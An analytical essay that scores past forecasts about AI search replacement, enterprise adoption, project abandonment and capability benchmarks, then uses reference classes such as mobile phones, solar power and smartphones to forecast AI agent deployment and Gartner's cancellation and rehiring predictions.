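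Google handles more than nine in ten desktop searches in the United States, so its volume is the best available test. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that queries were at an all-time high. By October they were growing at the fastest annual rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google has an interest in saying this, and neither statement included a figure. Some of the queries may also have gone to Google's own AI features, which are arguably not traditional search. But even if volume had stayed level since 2024, the size error would be 1.33 (1 / 0.75), and the growth Google reports would make it larger.

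Independent data is more mixed. Tubefilter (2026) reports data from Datos, a firm that tracks what people click on, showing that searches per American Google user fell by 20 percent in a year while the European figure barely changed. PPC Land (2026) gives newer Datos figures of 95.3 searches per American user in December 2025 and 102.5 in March 2026. If the December figure was 20 percent lower than a year earlier, the March figure was still about 14 percent below the December 2024 level. The newer figures cover only desktop computers, though, and about two-thirds of searches happen on phones. AI tools accounted for less than 2 percent of desktop web visits, so they can't have replaced a quarter of desktop searches unless people asked a great many questions per visit.

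PPC Land later misread a study by the marketing agency Fractl as finding a 29 percent decline in search volume, and declared that events had already "surpassed" Gartner's forecast. Fractl looked at about a million popular search terms, with a combined volume of 35.4 billion searches a month. Terms that lost volume accounted for about 10.29 billion of those searches, or 29 percent, but terms that gained volume accounted for about 10.31 billion, also 29 percent, and the total hardly changed. Fractl also surveyed 1,004 American consumers. Of these, 70 percent said they were using AI tools more than they had a year earlier, but only 17 percent said they were using traditional search less.

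Gartner was right that some people would replace searches with chatbot questions. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study that compared 2,041 Americans who started using chatbots regularly in the tools' first year with people who hadn't started yet. The new users searched as much as before for about 20 weeks, and then their searches fell by 21.7 percent. They still used search engines to find particular websites but asked them far fewer questions. Even if everyone had cut back by this much, total search volume would have fallen by less than 25 percent, and these early adopters were probably more enthusiastic about chatbots than most people.

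By January 2026 Gartner (2026) was describing AI tools as "far from replacing traditional channels". The forecast failed, but website owners who prepared for fewer visitors because of it may still have benefited. Google increasingly answers questions on its own results page, so people can search more while visiting fewer websites. Business Insider's traffic from search fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025.

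### Two forecasts that nobody can score properly

In October 2023 Gartner predicted that by 2026 more than 80 percent of enterprises would have used generative AI models or put applications built on them into production, up from less than 5 percent. The forecast is far too high if judged by the Census Bureau's latest figures, which show use by 25 percent of all American firms and 41 percent of those with at least 250 employees. Those figures cover only the past two weeks, however, while Gartner's wording would include a company where one programmer had tried a model once. On that reading, the forecast may well be true of large companies. Gartner was clearly right to expect rapid growth, but the forecast can't be scored because reasonable readings of it give different answers.

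Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a bolder forecast in March 2025. He said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Nobody measures what share of the world's code AI writes. Some AI companies may have passed 90 percent, since their programmers were among the first to use these tools, but Amodei didn't limit the forecast to them. Pichai said in April 2026 that Google's engineers were directing "fully autonomous digital task forces", but he didn't say how much of the code these produced.

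To test the forecast on its own code, a company would also have to decide what to count. Suppose an AI agent writes 900 lines and a programmer writes 100, and the team keeps 300 of the agent's lines and all of the programmer's. The agent has written 90 percent of the code but only 75 percent of the code the team keeps. Neither figure measures how much of the programmer's job AI has taken over.

### The abandoned projects

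In July 2024 Gartner (2024) predicted that at least 30 percent of generative AI projects would be "abandoned after proof of concept by the end of 2025". A proof of concept is a small trial to show that an idea can work. The forecast was cautious. Microsoft's 2019 survey had found that 30 percent of Internet of Things projects failed at the trial stage, so Gartner would be right if generative AI projects failed at about the same rate. Because the forecast said "at least", any higher rate would also make it correct.

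Gartner has since restated the forecast as a finding, with a higher number. Its undated web page *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* says that companies had abandoned at least 50 percent of projects by the end of "last year", presumably 2025. The page lists the same four causes as the forecast, in the same words: poor data quality, inadequate risk controls, escalating costs and unclear business value. Gartner cites an analysis of "hundreds of GenAI implementations", but it doesn't say how it chose them, how many companies had abandoned theirs, or what it counted as abandonment. Without those details, the page can't confirm the forecast.

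The best outside evidence is a survey that The Economist reported in 2025, in which 42 percent of companies had abandoned most of their generative AI pilots. That is a share of companies, whereas Gartner forecast a share of projects. If every company had started the same number of pilots, and "most" means more than half, those companies alone would have abandoned at least 21 percent of all pilots. The remaining companies would have had to drop about 16 percent of theirs to bring the total to Gartner's 30 percent. That seems likely, so the forecast was probably right, but nobody has published a proper count of projects.

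### The 95 percent figure

In the summer of 2025, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that 95 percent of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. They worked with Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops ways for AI agents to find and deal with each other. The claim covers results up to mid-2025 and is not a forecast, but people often quote it as proof that corporate AI has failed.

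Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Fortune (2025), whose article helped to spread the figure, describes a different sample of 150 interviews and 350 employees. The two accounts also differ on what the successful 5 percent achieved. Fortune reports "rapid revenue acceleration", while Challapally and colleagues say in one place that 5 percent of pilots are extracting millions in value and in another that 5 percent of organisations have put a specialised AI tool into production.

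Their data on how far organisations got shows where the number probably comes from. I added the last row, which is the third row divided by the second.

| | General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | AI tools for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |
| Implemented, as a share of those that piloted | 80% | 25% |

The 95 percent therefore includes the 80 percent of organisations that never piloted a specialised tool. Among those that did, the failure rate was 75 percent. Among pilots of general chatbots, it was only about 20 percent, though Challapally and colleagues say these chatbots mainly help individuals work faster and do little for profits.

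The researchers counted a specialised tool as successful only if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved a little money would fail this test, even though its return wouldn't be zero. BigDATAwire reports similar criticism of the definition, and complaints that the researchers didn't explain how they calculated the headline figure. The researchers measured returns six months after the pilot, which they acknowledge may be too soon for complicated systems. If the 5 percent came from the 52 interviews, it represents about three organisations, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 16 percent.

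Critics have also questioned the project's neutrality because of its ties to companies that are developing agent technology. Challapally and colleagues conclude that most AI tools fail because they don't learn from their users, and they name NANDA's own framework among those that will help determine which vendors succeed. The interviews are still reasonable evidence that specialised tools were hard to get into regular use in early 2025. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) likewise found that results varied between organisations. But Yotzov and colleagues' survey of nearly 6,000 executives is much better evidence that financial returns have been slow to arrive, since nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity.

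### The stall that didn't happen

During the interview about search, Kantrowitz objected that ChatGPT's growth had levelled off, and Antin agreed. Later in 2024 The Economist ran its article on AI losing hype. Neither made a forecast with a date or a number, so neither can be scored precisely. But anyone who concluded that AI use had stalled was in effect predicting that it would stay about the same, and that prediction did badly.

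ChatGPT's weekly users increased eightfold between late 2023 and 2025, so a forecast of no change would have had a size error of 8. The same forecast for the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services would have had a size error of 2.7 over about the same period. Kantrowitz was right to doubt that chatbots would take a quarter of search traffic by 2026, but a pause in ChatGPT's growth was poor evidence for that doubt.

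### Forecasts of capability

The best record of capability forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people predicted developments in AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological risks. They included experts in these fields and superforecasters, people who had predicted events very accurately in earlier competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers.

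Both groups greatly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
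| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four outcomes are a small sample, and they aren't independent, since a general speed-up in AI would raise all the scores together. The experts' 43.5 percent for QuALITY was hardly a mistake. But the misses are all in the same direction, and the Forecasting Research Institute found the same problem in another study, in which it asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic. According to the institute, AI crossed one critical threshold in early 2025 that most of the experts hadn't expected it to reach until 2030.

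Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. An AI lab can raise a benchmark score by training a better model, whereas removing carbon takes machines, sites, energy and somebody willing to pay. The contrast fits the idea that forecasters underestimate progress in the laboratory and overestimate deployment, although two climate questions are too few to establish it.

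Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters beat neither a simple rule that assumed no change nor one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

AI systems may now forecast about as well as the superforecasters who underestimated them. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the two on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy, and published the results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data show no clear difference, but they don't establish that the two are equal. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts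 date from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

### Capability, use, jobs and returns

Sorting the forecasts by what they were about makes the errors look much less random.

| Type of claim | Forecast | Best measure | Verdict |
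|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result | Gold-medal performance in July 2025 | Much too low |
| Capability | Hinton, 2016: better than radiologists by 2021 or 2026 | None for all types of scan | Unscorable |
| Use | Gartner, 2023: over 80% of enterprises by 2026 | 25% of US firms, 41% of large ones | Depends on the definition |
| Use | Sceptics, 2024: growth has levelled off | ChatGPT's weekly users up eightfold from late 2023 to 2025 | Much too low |
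| Use | Amodei, 2025: 90% of code by September 2025 | None | Unscorable |
| Replacing a product | Gartner, 2024: search volume down 25% by 2026 | Google reports record queries | Wrong |
| Replacing workers | Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | About 10% more US radiologists | Wrong |
| Financial return | Gartner, 2024: at least 30% of projects abandoned by end of 2025 | No independent count | Probably right |

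These are a handful of famous forecasts, so they can't give a reliable success rate. They do show that a correct forecast of one kind is weak evidence that the same person will be right about another. Someone who correctly predicted in 2022 that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad within three years could easily have also predicted, wrongly, mass unemployment among mathematicians by 2025. Someone who correctly predicted that radiologists would keep their jobs could just as easily have doubted that a chatbot would soon have hundreds of millions of users.

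The next important test concerns jobs. Amodei has warned that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years because of AI. More recently, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, he has argued that AI may also change some kinds of work and create more of it. The warning is hard to score because it says only that the jobs "could" disappear, and because employers use "entry-level" for very different jobs. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes a narrower question that will be easier to settle, about the share of new hires at the 15 top technology companies who will have no more than a year's experience in 2026, 2030 and 2040. The median expert expects the share to stay close to its current low level, and some of the panel give AI as a reason.

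## How to use past technologies when forecasting AI adoption

Past technologies can give a forecaster a starting estimate for AI adoption, but the estimate depends heavily on which ones they pick. A forecaster who used augmented reality as the comparison would divide every forecast by ten or more, while one who used mobile phones or solar panels would raise it. One current claim is that 60 percent of organisations will have deployed AI agents within two years. The best comparisons suggest about 35 percent.

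### The procedure

1. State the claim precisely enough to score it later.
2. Choose at least two reference classes before looking up how they turned out, and preferably two that you expect to disagree.
3. Take a base rate from each class, and note how many cases it contains and who selected them.
4. Adjust for named differences between AI and the past cases. "AI is different" isn't enough. Check whether the past cases really lacked the feature you are adjusting for.
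5. Give a range as well as a central estimate.
6. Write down which observation would change the forecast, and when it will be available.

People who disagree about AI adoption mostly disagree about which past cases are relevant and how AI differs from them.

### Forecasts that were far too low

3D printing, the Internet of Things and augmented reality are a biased sample, because people remember them partly for having disappointed. A forecaster who used only these three would conclude that adoption forecasts are nearly always too high.

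In the early 1980s the American telephone company AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey how many mobile phones would be in use in 2000. The Economist reported in 1999 that McKinsey's answer was about 900,000. At the end of 2000 the United States alone had about 109 million subscribers, according to the industry association CTIA, or about 120 times the forecast. The country had passed 900,000 subscribers in 1987, 13 years earlier than forecast. Accounts of the forecast are second-hand and differ on whether it covered the United States or the whole world. If it covered the whole world, the error was even larger.

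McKinsey had good reasons for its low forecast for mobile phones. The phones were heavy, the batteries ran down, coverage was patchy and calls were expensive. Critics of AR glasses make very similar complaints today. Engineers fixed the phones' defects within about fifteen years but have not yet fixed those of the glasses, so a list of defects is of little use to a forecaster without some estimate of how fast they are being reduced.

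The International Energy Agency (IEA) made the same kind of error with solar power. In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the IEA projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The Economist reported in 2024 that the world had passed that level in 2016. By the end of 2024 capacity was about 1,865 gigawatts, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. The IEA says that its scenarios show what would happen under particular government policies and aren't predictions. That is a fair defence, but anyone who relied on the 2009 projection to plan a power station would still have greatly underestimated the growth of solar power.

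The share of forecast doublings that took place is a useful measure for comparing these errors with the earlier ones. If a forecaster expects a quantity to grow fourfold (two doublings) and it only doubles, the share is 50 percent.

| Forecast | Growth forecast | Actual growth | Share of forecast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC: AR and VR revenue, 2016–2020 | 31-fold | 2.3-fold | 24% |
| Cisco: connected devices, 2010–2020 | 4-fold | 1.7-fold | 40% |
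| Gartner: IoT devices, 2015–2020 | 4.2-fold | 2.4-fold | 60% |
| Wohlers Associates: 3D printing revenue, 2013–2020 | 6.8-fold | 4.2-fold | 74% |
| Wohlers Associates: 3D printing revenue, 2012–2021 | 4.9-fold | 6.9-fold | 122% |
| IEA: solar capacity, 2009–2024 | 5.4-fold | 81-fold | 261% |

The solar row uses the growth that the IEA's projection implied by 2024. McKinsey's forecast isn't in the table because mobile service had barely begun, so there is no useful starting figure.

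The median for the five forecasts about hyped technologies is 60 percent, a much smaller discount than the errors in size suggest, because a modest error in the growth rate compounds into a large error in the total. But six famous forecasts can't provide a reliable base rate, and they are most useful for showing how widely forecasts vary.

### How much the choice of class matters

The claim about AI agents comes from Gartner's 2026 survey of technology executives, which put current deployment at 17 percent. A forecaster can compare this with past technologies by using odds, the share of organisations that have adopted divided by the share that haven't. On a standard S-curve, the odds grow by the same factor every year, whereas percentage growth slows as more organisations adopt.

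The odds at 17 percent are 0.17 / 0.83, or 0.205. At 60 percent they are 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5. That is a 7.3-fold increase in two years, or about 2.7-fold a year (the square root of 7.3).

The table applies the growth rates of other technologies to the same starting point of 17 percent. The smartphone figures come from the Pew Research Center.

| Reference class | Change in share | Growth in odds per year | From 17%, share after two years |
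|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of US factory power | Under 5% to 50%, 1899 to about 1919 | About 1.2 | About 22% |
| Smartphones, US adults | 35% to 56%, 2011–2013 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Generative AI at work, US workers | 31% to 41%, 2024–2025 | 1.5 | 33% |
| AI, EU businesses | 13.5% to 20%, 2024–2025 | 1.6 | 34% |
| AI, US firms | 18% to 25%, late 2025 to October 2026 | About 1.6 | About 35% |
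| Agents, according to executives' plans | 17% to 60% in two years | 2.7 | 60% |

A forecaster who thinks agents, like electric motors, are a reason to redesign the workplace would expect a figure of 22 percent of organisations. Starting from the same figure, one who trusts the executives would expect 60 percent, nearly three times as many.

The middle four rows are surprisingly similar, although they cover different populations. If the executives are right, agents will spread through organisations considerably faster than smartphones spread among American adults in the early 2010s. That is possible, but anyone who believes it should be able to explain why agents would spread faster.

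### The case for a discount

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument that AI adoption will be slow. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that separate limits apply to how quickly researchers develop new AI methods, companies build products with them, and people start using those products. They expect the economic effects to take decades.

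Safety is one limit on how fast AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of statistical models to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old techniques. Complicated models are harder to test. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Regulators also slow adoption in fields like medicine, often for good reason.

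Organisations also limit how fast AI is adopted. Much of what a company knows isn't written down, so developers may have to learn separately how each industry, or even each firm, does its work. Workers also need time to change their habits. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. By May 2026 the share had risen to 6.3 percent. If the two estimates are comparable, the share grew by at least 80 percent in under two years, which is fast, but it is still small.

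In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their argument, because the limits on adoption lie outside the technology. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay describing what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor judge it eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the social effects, which fits the wider record of AI forecasts.

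Their argument's main problem is that it's hard to score as a forecast. They describe their own thesis as almost tautological and decline to offer scenarios for 2035 or 2045, and a timescale of "decades" is too vague for a hospital to plan a budget around. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens agrees with them about slow adoption in safety-critical fields but thinks they still understate AI's impact. Forecasters can accept that adoption takes time without taking a particular view of how large the eventual effect will be.

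They also seem to have become less certain that their framework would hold if AI began to improve itself. In 2025 they said it would, but Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) says that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better ones. Narayanan still doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress does. They have founded a research organisation to collect evidence on this.

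The discount for slow adoption by organisations doesn't apply to every user. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in their newsletter that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. A student or a freelance translator can also start using AI without waiting for an organisation, which helps explain why ChatGPT spread faster than AI in hospitals.

Of the three technologies, the Internet of Things best supports their argument, because its projects often stalled for organisational reasons even when the sensors worked. VR also supports discounting adoption forecasts, but because most households didn't want a headset. That reason applies poorly to AI, since hundreds of millions of people already choose to use chatbots. A forecaster who applies the average error from all three technologies is therefore discounting AI partly for weak consumer demand, which it doesn't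 have.

### Is AI an exception?

The simplest argument for faster adoption is that AI is software and runs on devices people already own. This removes the need to buy or wear new hardware, which did the most damage to the AR forecasts. It is a good reason to forecast many users, but weak evidence that AI will transform what they do. AR on phones had the same advantage, and it attracted many users without changing much about how they work or shop. Internet of Things projects often used existing networks too, but companies still had to install the sensors and make sense of the data.

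The second argument is about prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on an exam in PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. They estimate that the price of AI is falling four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing did and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

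How fast AI prices fall depends on what researchers measure and when. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, from about 3-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article suggested that part of the fall comes from AI companies selling at a loss, which they couldn't do indefinitely.

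Even a real 13-fold fall in the price of AI may hardly change what a customer pays for finished work. Suppose an insurer spends $1 on AI to process a claim and $9 on an employee to check the result. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls from $10 to $9.08, or about 9 percent. The insurer saves a large amount only when it trusts the AI enough to check less.

Home 3D printers and VR headsets failed to spread even though they were cheap. Low prices help most when people already want the product, as they did with mobile phones, so falling prices are a stronger reason to expect adoption of AI than they were for VR.

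A third difference is that one AI product has many uses. The same chatbot can draft a letter, explain a contract and find a mistake in a program, and a company that buys it for one of these gets the others at no extra cost. Promoters made a similar claim for the Internet of Things, but GE had to redo much of its work on Predix for each kind of machine. In this respect a chatbot is more like a smartphone. The advantage is smaller for agents, because a company has to give each agent access to particular systems and test it on a particular job.

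The fourth argument has no real parallel in the three records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI's help accounts for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly, omitting the restriction to well-defined tasks.

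METR's estimate is also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests. It drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

Cotra (2026) draws the boldest conclusion, arguing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. If the acceleration does compound, electric motors and smartphones would be of very little use in predicting what happens next. But faster progress today doesn't establish that the acceleration will compound, and progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to the messier work that most organisations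 do.

Faster development also shortens only part of the delay before people use a product. Suppose a hospital tool needs one more year to improve the model, two years for trials and approval, and two years for installation and staff training. If AI doubles the speed of model improvement, the wait falls from five years to four and a half. If AI also halves the time for installation and training, the wait falls to three and a half years.

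The most important question for adoption is whether AI speeds up the work of adopting it. An agent might be able to write the software that links two hospitals' record systems, which is the sort of job that held back the Internet of Things. 3D printers and headsets couldn't do this kind of work. But an agent can't approve itself for medical use, and a hospital will still want people to decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes. The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own adoption would be a shrinking gap between the date organisations buy an AI product and the date most of the intended staff use it regularly.

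### A forecast for AI agents

To forecast how many organisations will deploy agents, start with the executives' plans and ask how much of the planned growth will happen. If adoption grows at half the planned rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, the odds grow by √2.7, or about 1.65, each year. After two years they are

0.205 × 1.65² = 0.56

which is an adoption rate of about 36 percent. Adoption then takes four years to reach 60 percent.

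The halving is an assumption, and the table shows how much depends on it.

| Share of planned rate | Growth in odds per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Time to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 | 36% | 60% | 92% | 2 years |
| 75% | 2.1 | 30% | 48% | 80% | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 1.65 | 25% | 36% | 60% | 4 years |
| 25% | 1.3 | 21% | 25% | 36% | 8 years |

Two comparisons suggest that half is a reasonable choice. It implies almost the same growth in odds as that of AI use among American firms in 2026, and it is a little below the median of 60 percent for the five forecasts about hyped technologies. But neither comparison tests what executives say about their own plans. Earlier editions of Gartner's survey would be the ideal reference class, because they would show how many organisations that planned to adopt a technology within two years did so.

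Software suppliers are adding agents to products that organisations already pay for, which should speed up adoption. But agents can take actions as well as answer questions, so companies need to control what they do, which should slow adoption. Gartner (2026) says the tools for monitoring AI are still immature and that many suppliers cover only part of the problem. These effects roughly cancel out, so a sensible forecast is about 35 percent after two years, with a range of 25 to 50 percent.

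The forecaster can first check the forecast after one year. If the executives are right, about 36 percent of organisations will have deployed agents by then, compared with 25 percent if adoption grows at half that rate. If a comparable survey finds 35 percent, the forecaster should move the forecast most of the way towards the executives' plans. But the forecaster would first need to settle the starting date, because in October 2026 Gartner was still giving 17 percent as the share "today". If adoption jumps because a supplier has switched on agents for all its customers, the forecaster should also report how many organisations use them regularly.

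### Two open forecasts from Gartner

Gartner expects organisations to cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. It first made the forecast in June 2025, citing rising costs and unclear business value, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025). It repeated the forecast in October 2026.

As with generative AI pilots, adoption could still be rapid even if many projects were cancelled. An organisation with three projects, each with an independent 40 percent chance of cancellation, has a 94 percent chance of keeping at least one (1 − 0.4³).

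Earlier corporate technology projects are the obvious reference class for AI agent projects. Gartner's 40 percent falls between the 30 and 60 percent that Microsoft and Cisco found for Internet of Things trials, so the forecast could come true without anything unusual going wrong with agents. Agents also have reliability problems because they take actions. A reasonable estimate is a 60 percent chance that Gartner is right about the projects already under way in June 2025.

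The answer could change if later projects also count. If organisations had 100 projects in June 2025 and cancelled 45 of them by the deadline, the cancellation rate would be 45 percent. If they had also started another 300 and cancelled 75 of those by then, the rate for all 400 would be 30 percent, partly because the newer projects would have had less time to be cancelled.

Researchers also have to decide which projects involve agents. Gartner estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents offer real ones, and that many of the rest have just renamed their chatbots or assistants. To test the forecast, researchers would need a random sample of organisations, a dated list of their agent projects and the status of each project at the end of 2027. They would also need a rule for how to count projects that an organisation merges, pauses or moves to another supplier.

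Gartner's other forecast, about rehiring, changed between statements. In June 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that "up to 30%" of employees displaced by AI would be rehired by 2029. In September Gartner (2026) said 30 percent "will need to be rehired". In October Gartner (2026) said 30 percent "will be rehired", but its headline added the condition that organisations don't overhaul their workforce planning.

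These are three different forecasts. "Up to 30%" would be correct even if nobody were rehired. Whether a company *needs* to rehire someone is a matter of opinion. Only the October wording could clearly turn out to be wrong, and even then Gartner could say that organisations avoided the problem by following its advice.

"Rehired" could refer to the people or the jobs. If the same people have to return to the same employer, 30 percent seems very unlikely, because many will have found other work or won't want to go back. If a new person in the old role counts, the forecast is much more plausible, but researchers would need to separate those hires from normal growth and turnover.

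The number of layoffs attributed to AI is a possible starting count. HCAMag's *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had recorded 116,175 American job cuts in 2026 for which employers cited AI. Applied to those cuts, Gartner's forecast would mean about 35,000 rehires. But companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and they don't always carry out the cuts they announce.

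Payroll records could show how many of the workers returned to the same employer. To count refilled jobs, researchers would need each company's headcount by role before the layoffs, just after them and in 2029, along with the same figures for similar companies that made no AI layoffs. They would also have to decide whether the deadline is the beginning or the end of 2029.

Some evidence should arrive sooner. Tom's Guide's *Half of AI job cuts will be reversed by 2027* reports another Gartner prediction, that half of the companies that replaced customer service staff with AI will rehire them by 2027. That forecast counts companies rather than jobs, so it could come true even if those companies rehired only 1 percent of the workers they cut.
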